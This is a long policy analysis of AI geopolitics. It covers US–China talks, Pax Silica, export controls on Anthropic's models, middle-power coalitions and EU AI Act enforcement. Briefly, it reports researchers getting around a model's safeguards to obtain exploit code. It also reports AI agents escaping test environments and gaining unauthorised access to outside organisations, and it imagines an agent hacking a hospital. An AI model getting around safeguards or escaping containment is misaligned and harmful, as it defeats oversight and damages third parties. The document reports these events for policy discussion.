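In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement. According to Brookings, the draft describes signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

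The department has since taken a similar position in public. Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026) reports that the department said countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that promote a competing vision of AI. Because of the word "substantively", a country could still be a trusted partner if it signed the Chinese agreement but did very little with it.

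The draft's obvious target is China's organisation, but Brookings points out that the text never mentions China. Its wording could also cover a joint project among Japan, South Korea and Europe that doesn't involve China. If the United States reads the draft that way, it could limit what its allies build together as well as what they sign with China.

Brookings expects that the United States could respond to an independent AI project by putting conditions on chip licences, tightening the terms of cloud contracts or using security relationships to discourage members. The project would aim to reduce dependence on the United States but would initially rely on American hardware, because Japan's Noetra, the proposed starting point for a middle-power coalition, plans to train its models on about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

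Much of the joint work that governments have done doesn't need permission from the United States or China. The *International AI Safety Report* went ahead without an American nominee on its advisory panel, and Canada joined Europe's supercomputer programme without asking Washington to negotiate the terms. The two powers can limit frontier models much more easily than they can limit reports, training courses or shared tests.

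### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two powers have engaged with each other more than one would expect in a deadlock. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists and criminals. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between the governments.

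Analysts wanted different things from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hoped for agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thought they could create a crisis-management mechanism with red lines on matters such as cyber operations and biosecurity. MacCarthy and Schonander considered both ideas too ambitious. They wanted technical experts to exchange testing methods and safeguards for a short list of risks, without either side making its precautions depend on concessions from the other.

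Such an exchange avoids much of the enforcement problem. If American experts show their Chinese counterparts how to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, China has its own reasons to use the method. But the exchange won't lead either side to adopt precautions it considers too burdensome, and those are the precautions for which an agreement would matter most.

MacCarthy and Schonander also wanted to keep export controls and access to American models off the agenda. They urged the United States to send both senior officials and technical experts. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the United States had sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

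The first dialogue of 2026 was also tied to trade. The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during the latest round of trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Linking the talks to trade gives them senior backing, but a dispute over chips or tariffs could more easily disrupt them.

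During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the governments took more concrete steps, agreeing to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that they also planned another exchange on AI risks and benefits by November. The channel resembles a commitment MacCarthy and Schonander had allowed for, to make contact between scheduled meetings when something urgent happens.

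How the channel would work is still unclear. On 17 November, the talks were still due, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes its controls and breaks into a Chinese hospital's systems. Someone in Washington has to decide that it is serious enough to report, reach a person in Beijing who understands the message, and convince them it was not a deliberate attack. If the governments haven't settled these steps beforehand, the warning may arrive too late or cause alarm itself.

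Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting didn't describe any specific safety mechanism.

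Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His description was ambiguous, because he said humans should be involved in "any" such decision but also that AI should not act autonomously in "major" military actions. If a ship's defences fired on an incoming drone without human approval, that might break the first version but not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

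The United States and China can evidently discuss AI risks while they continue to compete over chips. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Shenzhen was nevertheless the presidents' third meeting of the year, with another expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

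For other countries, this record partly supports the claim that the United States and China set the limits. The two powers created the incident channel in about four months, while the Council of Europe's AI convention still needs ratifications after two years. But the channel connects only their two governments, so if an American model causes damage in Kenya, a US warning to China doesn't help the Kenyan government.

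### Bargaining between the blocs

A more hopeful view is that the rivalry gives other countries bargaining power. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in Fortune, calls them "swing countries". Washington already has a network of allies and Beijing needs partners to build an alternative coalition, so a country that could plausibly work with either can ask both for better terms.

How much a country can ask for depends on its second-best offer. Suppose a country values the American package at 6 and the Chinese one at 2, and Washington makes it choose. Washington can impose conditions that reduce the American package's value to the country by up to 4 before the Chinese package becomes the better choice. If the Chinese package were worth 5, Washington could reduce that value by only 1. A second offer therefore gives a country little bargaining power if everyone knows it is much worse than the first.

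Chinese commentators think third countries have already influenced the talks between the United States and China. Asia Times reports that they believe Washington sought the September discussions because it feared losing ground after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. The commentators have an interest in presenting the new organisation as a success, and the alarm over Mythos explains Washington's decision at least as well.

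Kazakhstan is the clearest test, because it joined both blocs. Its AI minister went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica and to Shanghai three weeks later for the founding of China's organisation. The country has critical minerals and cheap electricity, which AI companies want. Its government signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data center valley", and local officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

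These are large sums for a country of about 21 million people, but joining both blocs probably didn't produce them. The record year for Chinese investment came before Kazakhstan signed either agreement. Minerals and cheap power would probably have attracted investors anyway, and not choosing between the blocs mainly let the country keep dealing with both. Kazakhstan also hopes to influence AI standards, but that is harder than attracting investment.

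Kazakhstan's position may not last. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, calls it "very precarious" and says the country doesn't want a "binary choice". The United States can narrow Kazakhstan's options without expelling it from Pax Silica. If the new data centres use advanced American chips, the November restrictions could make it harder to rent computing power to Chinese companies.

Brokerage is more ambitious than hedging, since a broker helps the rivals deal with each other. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that AI's opacity creates an opening for "technological swing states", middle powers with real technical ability and some freedom to choose which powers they align with. Even complete access to a model's weights may not reveal why it gives a particular answer, so governments rely on audits, certificates and disclosure, much as drug regulators rely on clinical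 trials without always knowing how a medicine works. When the great powers can't verify each other's claims, a trusted third country might certify those claims.

Tran's swing states can delay commitments, align with different powers on different subjects, or translate between competing sets of rules. Singapore, for example, might design a safety certificate that both American and Chinese regulators would accept.

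Singapore could not issue a certificate without some inspection, and according to Chatham House's account of the deadlock, China refuses to let third parties examine confidential weights and training. But Chinese developers publish the weights of most of their models, so a Singaporean laboratory can test those without asking Beijing. Brokers could therefore realistically help compare released models. A treaty on dangerous AI would need them to verify promises about secret training runs, which would be much harder.

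South Korea, one of Tran's cases, has more to bargain with than Kazakhstan. Brookings describes it as a leading producer of the high-bandwidth memory that the American technology industry depends on. The country is also a significant developer of AI models. Its science ministry, using a list by the research group Epoch AI, counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones.

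Yet South Korea joined Pax Silica before the EU did, which Brookings takes as a sign that allies follow Washington by default when they have no framework of their own. Leicht's point about South Korea's dependence on American security guarantees helps explain this. Threatening to withhold memory chips could damage an alliance that South Korea needs for its defence, and Brookings advises against using such supplies as pressure. The countries that could withhold the most tend to be those that a dispute with the United States would hurt most. Japan and the Netherlands, which supply important parts of the chip industry and have also signed Pax Silica, face the same problem.

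South Korea has nevertheless introduced its own legal requirements for AI companies and is paying for national models. The EU, another signatory, has kept its AI Act, though it has postponed some obligations. Brookings describes the draft letter as being about joining rival initiatives, and nothing in that description would require Seoul to repeal a law.

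## Building together or buying from abroad: cost, capability and security of access

Many governments joined Pax Silica to keep their access to American frontier models, but they got no exemption when the US Commerce Department restricted two of those models on 12 June 2026. People who want countries to build AI together see this as a reason not to depend on American suppliers. Those who favour buying from abroad can reply that most access returned within three weeks, while a substitute would take years to build.

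### The June suspension

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that blocked requests that seemed to seek help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

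The Commerce Department's letter, which Anthropic received on 12 June, required the company to get a licence to export or transfer either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Even Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately. Because the company could not check nationalities, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

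The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, called the finding narrow and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. The company later tested weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities.

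An unnamed senior administration official blamed Anthropic, saying the company had responded recklessly to the problem and damaged the government's trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Nobody outside the department had much chance to object to the order beforehand. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). In a letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called the order a significant new application of export control powers. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question.

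Access returned in stages. On 26 June the department let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also covered those organisations' foreign employees. A French engineer at an approved American bank could therefore use the model, but a French government agency could not.

On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5, even though the controls on it had been withdrawn.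 Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government, and Quartz (2026) described the model as restricted on 9 July.

OpenAI limited a release without being ordered to. On 26 June, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government had requested this and that such a process should not become the long-term default. The limits also covered the model's two cheaper versions. After more government testing, OpenAI released all three versions to the public on 9 July.

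A White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that companies decide on their own releases and that "no such permission is required or granted". The official cited an executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licences for releasing models. But according to CyberScoop, Lutnick had said his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. An order and a request both kept the newest models from buyers abroad, so the legal difference mattered little to them.

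### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much a country loses in such an episode depends on what it can use instead. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), by three Carnegie Endowment researchers, calls the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". It combines this premium with the speed of frontier progress to describe four scenarios, each with its own best strategy for middle powers.

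They put "Chokepoint World" where progress is fast and the gap is large. The table places the other three where their names seem to fit and gives the strategy that the two variables suggest for each.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slower progress | Adopt for Advantage: buy or download good models and put them to work better than other countries do | Tiered Access: negotiate for a place among the countries allowed to use the best models |
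| Faster progress | Transform or Die: reorganise companies and public services quickly, because competitors have the same tools | Chokepoint World: hold something the United States needs, so that cutting off access would hurt it too |

In Chokepoint World, one or a few companies build systems that others can't easily copy. Large amounts of computing power bring large gains, and the developers keep their methods secret. They also learn to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States can then restrict the best models and has a reason to, since they would have cyber and military uses well beyond those of Mythos.

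Winter-Levy and colleagues think a position in the supply chain is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers' standing most. If the premium is large, a supplier of essential machines or memory chips can retaliate if the United States cuts off its access. If the premium is small, that protection matters less, but the supplier still earns money because people need chips to run cheap models. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* also expects the industry's upstream bottleneck to remain concentrated and powerful, even though it describes the gap between leading and open-weight models as fairly small.

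Most states with limited leverage can't follow this advice soon. Carnegie's example is Taiwan, which began investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s. A government that starts now might gain bargaining power only after the present dispute is over. States without a chokepoint can still keep their options open and watch which world is emerging, as Carnegie also recommends.

In these scenarios, a country most needs its own frontier model when the premium is large, which is also when it is hardest to build one. When the premium is small, a coalition could probably catch up, but its members could instead buy or download a model that is nearly as good. Pooling looks best where the gap is large but progress is slow enough for a latecomer to close it. The Carnegie researchers point out that this combination may be less likely than it looks on a grid, because heavy spending on computing power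 can produce both fast progress and a large lead.

### American and European spending

Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. Plans have since grown, and the figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) add up to as much as $740 billion for the first four companies alone.

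The EU's main answer is its gigafactory programme. In February 2025 the EU announced InvestAI, which was meant to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for gigafactories. About half of the public money in the July 2026 tender, up to €10 billion, comes from the EU, and national governments provide the rest. The European Commission hopes this funding will attract at least €20 billion from private investors.

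The public commitment has shrunk, but if the private money arrives, the total would be €30 billion, which is more than the 2025 figure. At the exchange rate Brookings uses, that is about $35 billion, which the five American companies spend in 18 days. They spend the equivalent of the public share in about six days.

At the prices in Leicht's budget, $35 billion would buy and house roughly 365,000 chips, an eighth of the number in his plan. The tender would also spread them across up to seven sites.

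These comparisons make Europe's position look somewhat worse than it is. The American companies build data centres for hundreds of millions of customers, and much of that capacity will run existing models, store files or serve advertisements. A coalition that wanted a model for governments and hospitals would not have to match that capacity. Leicht's project would spend less than a fifth of the American total each year.

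A large lead in spending has also not produced an equally large lead in capability. Brookings cites an estimate that private AI investment in 2025 was about $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding, so the true ratio is lower than 23 to 1. Still, Chinese models are only months behind American ones. South Korea, with far less money, put four models on Epoch AI's list of notable ones in the first half of 2026, though they don't match the best American and Chinese systems.

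### How much computing power a good model takes

Anthropic has since published evidence that the largest budgets may be based on overestimates of training compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that most of the recent growth in model capabilities has come from better algorithms. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Outside estimates of the compute used had typically been too high.

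By a rough calculation, a coalition with the 27,500 Nvidia chips in Noetra's plans could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 105 days. This assumes that each chip is only as fast as an H100, an Nvidia chip two generations older, which does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training at 40 per cent of its peak speed. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the run would cost around $210 million, about 3 per cent of what Abecassis and colleagues projected for the most expensive run of 2028.

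A medium-sized coalition can probably afford the final training run of a very good model, but it may not know what to run. Developers learn that from many experiments, most of which never become products. Those experiments need computing power, which Kaplan still calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A new project would also need people who know which methods work. It could hire some of them from existing developers, as Leicht proposes, but those developers would keep improving their methods.

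The evidence also weakens the case for a joint model. If better algorithms let Noetra train a strong model cheaply, they let Moonshot and Alibaba do so too, and those companies will probably publish theirs. Lower training costs therefore make pooling more affordable but also less necessary.

Abecassis and colleagues recommend that countries share the first, general stage of training and then, instead of trying to copy the leaders, bet on promising areas where matching other developers' scale matters less. They see reliability as one such area, since a bank or a power company won't hand over important work to a system it can't trust.

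### Noetra's American chips

Noetra has advantages that a coalition of governments would take years to assemble. Japan's industrial research agency selected it, and its investors include a large bank. Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda take part in the research. Noetra can also use decades of data from Japanese factories, which American developers don't have.

But the United States can require a licence before Nvidia ships chips to Noetra, as it did in 2025 for sales of the H20 chip to China, a decision it later reversed. Buying elsewhere doesn't always help, because American rules also cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. France's Mistral has a similar problem, since it relies increasingly on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers.

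Owning chips still gives a country more time than renting access to a model. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 on the evening the letter arrived. An export order against Noetra would stop its next delivery of chips, but those already in a Japanese data centre would ordinarily keep running. A hospital using Noetra's models might notice nothing at first. The project would fall behind over a year or two as its hardware aged, which is long enough to negotiate or find other suppliers.

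To lengthen that period, Brookings suggests that coalition members could stockpile chips together, develop their own chips for running models, and support manufacturers such as Japan's Rapidus and South Korea's Samsung. It accepts that none of these measures would close the gap at the frontier. Stockpiling is also expensive, because unused chips lose value with each new generation.

### CERN, Airbus and ITER

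CERN and Airbus, the usual models for a joint AI project, both succeeded, but under conditions that AI only partly shares.

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954. Members pay according to their national income, so they don't have to renegotiate their shares for each new machine. They concentrated the accelerators at one main site, while universities in many countries design and build parts of the detectors. The founding convention excludes military work and requires CERN to publish its results, so members have little to keep secret from one another.

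CERN also had no commercial competitor, so a delay held up physicists' work but did not drive customers elsewhere. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, the machine first ran in 2008, and physicists expect to use it into the 2040s. An AI cluster that took 14 years to build would be obsolete by the time it was finished.

The payment formula and the single main site would suit a joint AI project. The publication rule would suit safety research or the open laboratory that the G7 science academies want, but not a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5, because publishing its weights would also give it to criminals.

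Airbus is a better precedent for a project that has to sell its products. French and German manufacturers founded it in 1970, and Spanish and British ones joined later. Governments lent money to develop each aircraft and recovered it from sales, so they shared the early risk without paying for every plane. The first model, the A300, used General Electric engines, so Airbus could compete with Boeing while depending on an American supplier for a vital part, much as Noetra would depend on Nvidia.

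Airbus took a long time to succeed, however. It received almost no orders in 1976 and 1977, until Eastern Air Lines borrowed four aircraft for six months and then bought 23. It did not deliver more planes than Boeing in a year until 2003. An airline that bought an A300 in 1978 could fly it profitably for two decades, even after better aircraft appeared, whereas an AI model may be out of date within a year. Airlines also wanted a second manufacturer so that Boeing could not dictate prices. Governments have a similar reason to want another supplier of AI, but open-weight models already give them one.

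Dividing the work among the partners later caused problems. In 2006, engineers found that wiring from Hamburg did not fit the A380 airliner in Toulouse, because the German and French teams had used incompatible versions of their design software. The mistake helped delay the aircraft by more than a year.

ITER has a more serious form of the same weakness. Its seven members (the EU, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea) mainly contribute components made by their own industries. Each wants its companies to learn how to make the difficult parts, so the members divided even single structures among themselves. European and South Korean manufacturers each made sections of the steel vessel that will hold the hot gas. Some sections arrived with surfaces that did not line up for welding, and cracks appeared in cooling pipes elsewhere in the machine. These defects and the pandemic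 delayed the project, and research is now due to start in 2034.

ITER is building something no one has built before, so some delay was likely under any arrangement. But the division of work made errors harder to prevent, because ITER's central organisation could not simply choose the best manufacturer or dismiss a bad one. A coalition would repeat the mistake if it gave every member a data centre in return for joining. Chips that train one model have to exchange data constantly, so seven separate sites would usually train it more slowly than one large one. Cash contributions and a director free to choose suppliers would avoid much of this, but they would also remove one of the main reasons governments join.

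### Open-weight models as a fallback

A foreign supplier cannot switch off an open-weight model that a government has stored on its own servers. Researchers at oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, describe a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models keep catching up with the frontier within months. They conclude that, "for now", most countries can get AI good enough for their strategic needs without developing frontier models.

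Developers already use such models heavily. ORF Middle East reports that by April 2026 Chinese models handled more than 45 per cent of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models, up from under 2 per cent in October 2024. OpenRouter's customers choose models mostly by price and performance, so they may not be typical of ministries or banks, but their choices show that many developers find the alternatives good enough to use.

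The best models also seem to offer only a modest advantage for ordinary work. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, puts mid-tier models at 90 per cent of the best models' capability for a sixth of the cost. Choosing a cheaper model does not necessarily make access more secure, though. OpenAI's mid-tier GPT-5.6 model was held back along with the flagship, so a country that had switched to it to save money would have been no better protected against losing access.

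A country that wants a fallback needs a model's weights, enough chips to run them and staff who have practised switching to that model before an emergency. For many poorer governments, the chips are the hardest part. Renting a Chinese model through a foreign data centre doesn't provide a fallback. Alibaba, for instance, has arranged for the American company Fireworks AI to host its Qwen 3.6 Plus model on Western infrastructure. Customers of that service depend on a Chinese developer for the model and an American company for access.

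The model will also become outdated. A downloaded copy keeps working but doesn't improve unless somebody trains it further, and its developers may stop publishing new versions. China's government could order them to stop. According to ORF Middle East, Beijing has signalled that a company can't take a model developed in China outside Beijing's regulatory reach by restructuring through Singapore. Even if Beijing does nothing, the November restrictions on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies might slow new versions.

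For some tasks, a model that is months behind is a poor substitute. Anthropic's tests showed that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5, but that was routine defensive work. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. A bank facing attackers with a comparable model would want the best available defence, and no open-weight model would provide it.

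### Safer ways to buy

Some advocates of buying think countries can make themselves harder to cut off. Forethought suggests that middle powers host secure data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access, adopt AI widely so that losing their business would hurt the companies, and buy shares in the companies once they are listed. It also argues that most of the gains from AI should arise outside the United States, because most of the workers, factories and other resources that AI makes more productive are there. If so, a country can gain a lot without owning a model.

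These measures give a company reasons to keep serving its foreign customers, but Anthropic already had many such reasons in June and still complied with the order. Foreign data centres might have more influence on Washington if American companies came to depend on them. This would be a small version of Carnegie's chokepoint strategy. Chatham House thinks aligning with a superpower can be the most rational choice for a country with acute security threats or little technical capacity, but warns that the weaker country has few options if the superpower's priorities change.

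The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects this approach for Europe. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026), she argues that Leicht's proposal to combine Europe's industrial data and expertise with American frontier models would let the American companies capture more of the European economy. The objection is strongest where a manufacturer hands over the data that makes it competitive. Silicon Continent sees less risk where users keep full control of their data, since an AI company would then find it hard to profit from what those users learn.

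Other buyers care more about steady supply than about ownership. Zenobia Chan argues in The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026) that the region needs AI that is locally relevant, continuously available and politically accessible, regardless of which great power makes the smartest model. A slightly weaker model on a server in Jakarta would have met that standard in June, when Fable 5 did not. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* expects rapid progress in AI to frustrate middle powers' hopes of autonomy, though it also expects the leading powers to remain dependent on others for resources.

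### What would settle the dispute

The EU, Canada and Australia together produce about $25 trillion a year, so Leicht's project would cost them 0.5 per cent of their output each year. If a year without American frontier models would cost them 5 per cent, and their own model would prevent all of that loss, the project is worth its price as insurance when the annual chance of losing access for a year is at least 10 per cent.

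If an open-weight model would prevent four-fifths of the loss at little cost, the joint model would save only the remaining 1 per cent of output, and the chance of a cut-off would have to be 50 per cent for the project to break even. The project is even harder to justify as insurance against brief interruptions. A 19-day suspension every year would cost about 0.26 per cent of output, roughly half the price of the project, even if the countries had no fallback.

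These numbers are hypothetical, and they leave out both what the project might earn from customers and the possibility Leicht fears most, a permanent loss of access. Someone who thinks a permanent loss is likely should support pooling even if every interruption so far has been short.

If the United States exempts allies from its next restrictions or restores their access within days, buying will look safer than it did in June. If it keeps foreign governments from using models like Mythos 5 for months while American companies use them, the argument for an independent source will get stronger. The evidence so far is mixed, because Fable 5 came back quickly but the foreign Mythos partners had to wait.

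The choice between building and buying also depends on how the AI market develops. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) considers the market unsettled and sorts its possible futures by whether AI models become interchangeable and whether entry takes a great deal of capital. If models become interchangeable, a country can switch suppliers, so building its own is mostly a waste. If models stay different and entry is expensive, a joint project would be valuable but might not catch up. The best scenario for a project such as Noetra is Gahntz's "Specialized Frontiers", where models differ and entry is cheap, because a coalition could lead in industrial robots without matching OpenAI at everything else. But Noetra's robotics model is still years away, and governments have to choose now.

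They could learn more by running a test in their own offices. A tax agency or a hospital group could switch from its American model to an open-weight one for a week and record which work slowed or stopped. The test would replace the assumed 5 per cent with a measured figure, at least for short interruptions, and would cost very little compared with a data centre.

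## Whether states without large AI firms can make those firms comply

A hospital that can switch to another model for a week is less vulnerable to its supplier. The government's leverage over that supplier depends mainly on how much the company earns in the country and whether it expects the government to act.

Suppose several states demand a safety measure that would cost an AI company 100, and threaten to shut the company out of their markets if it refuses. The company does better to comply if

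p × S > C

S is the profit at stake in those markets, p is the chance that the states really act, and C is the cost of complying. If each state puts 40 of profit at stake, the company's expected loss from refusing is as follows.

| States making the threat | Profit at stake | Expected loss at a 50% chance of action | Expected loss at an 80% chance of action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 40 | 20 | 32 |
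| Three | 120 | 60 | 96 |
| Four | 160 | 80 | 128 |
| Six | 240 | 120 | 192 |

A single state fails to make the company comply, even if the company is certain that the state will act. Four states fail if the company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they will act, but succeed if it thinks the chance is 80 per cent. Six states at 50 per cent do nearly as well as four at 80 per cent.

These figures assume that each state acts regardless of what the others do. Suppose instead that the four agree to act only if all of them do, and that each independently has an 80 per cent chance of holding firm. The chance that all four hold firm is then 41 per cent, and the company's expected loss falls to 66, so it refuses to comply. This condition protects each state from acting alone, but it also lets the company stop all four by winning over just one.

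The company's home government can also weaken the threat. A state that values a rule at 10 and expects to lose 30 in retaliatory tariffs will probably back down, and a company that knows this has little reason to comply. If American pressure reduces the four states' credibility from 80 to 50 per cent, their threat fails even though their markets are no smaller.

In *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (2026), Lindsay Newman of Chatham House thinks governments have already lost much of their power to companies. Newman points out that Nvidia's market value is only slightly below Germany's annual GDP. This comparison makes companies look larger than they are, because market value reflects all the future profits investors expect, while GDP measures one year's output. A rich company may also have more to lose in a foreign market than a poor one.

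Newman also recounts a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration over military use of Anthropic's models. The administration afterwards designated the company a supply-chain risk. Like the June suspension, this episode is better evidence of a home government's power over a company than of the company's power over governments.

### The EU's AI Act

Most of the EU's 27 members host no leading AI developer, but together they control a market that few companies want to lose. Under the AI Act, anyone who sells a general-purpose model there must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over a model.

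In 2025, 13 independent experts drew up a voluntary code of practice that describes how to meet these duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. TechInformed found no Chinese companies among the first signatories, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are still not on the Commission's list.

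A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the law. It has to prove compliance in some other way, and it can expect more requests for information and more detailed questions (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The code therefore works partly by making compliance easier for companies that sign. This reduces C in the calculation above, which helps even when the threat of punishment is weak.

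The Commission's AI Office could not punish anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026, so in the spring it depended on what companies offered voluntarily. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because it came at short notice. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

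Since August, the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to fix it or withdraw it from the EU. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3 per cent of Alphabet's turnover would be more than €9 billion. These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the office can fine a company just for ignoring its questions, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

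The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that these included companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Some developers had therefore failed to meet a legal duty for a year, during which nobody could fine them.

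The Commission asked tougher questions after two incidents during the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission asked again, about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still gathering information late that month.

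So far, developers have provided signatures, documents and answers, which is more than any state with limited leverage has obtained alone. It is harder to tell whether they have changed how they train or contain their models. An open letter summarised by Uuk warns that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them.

The European Commission's AI Office would need more staff to do that. It had 145 people, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, a Commission official told Tech Policy Press (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed adding 38 people to the office. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and expects its first three to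 six months to set the tone for years.

Officials have also threatened the maximum penalty. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls this the sharpest tool in the Act. But a company may take a smaller penalty more seriously if the Commission is more likely to impose it.

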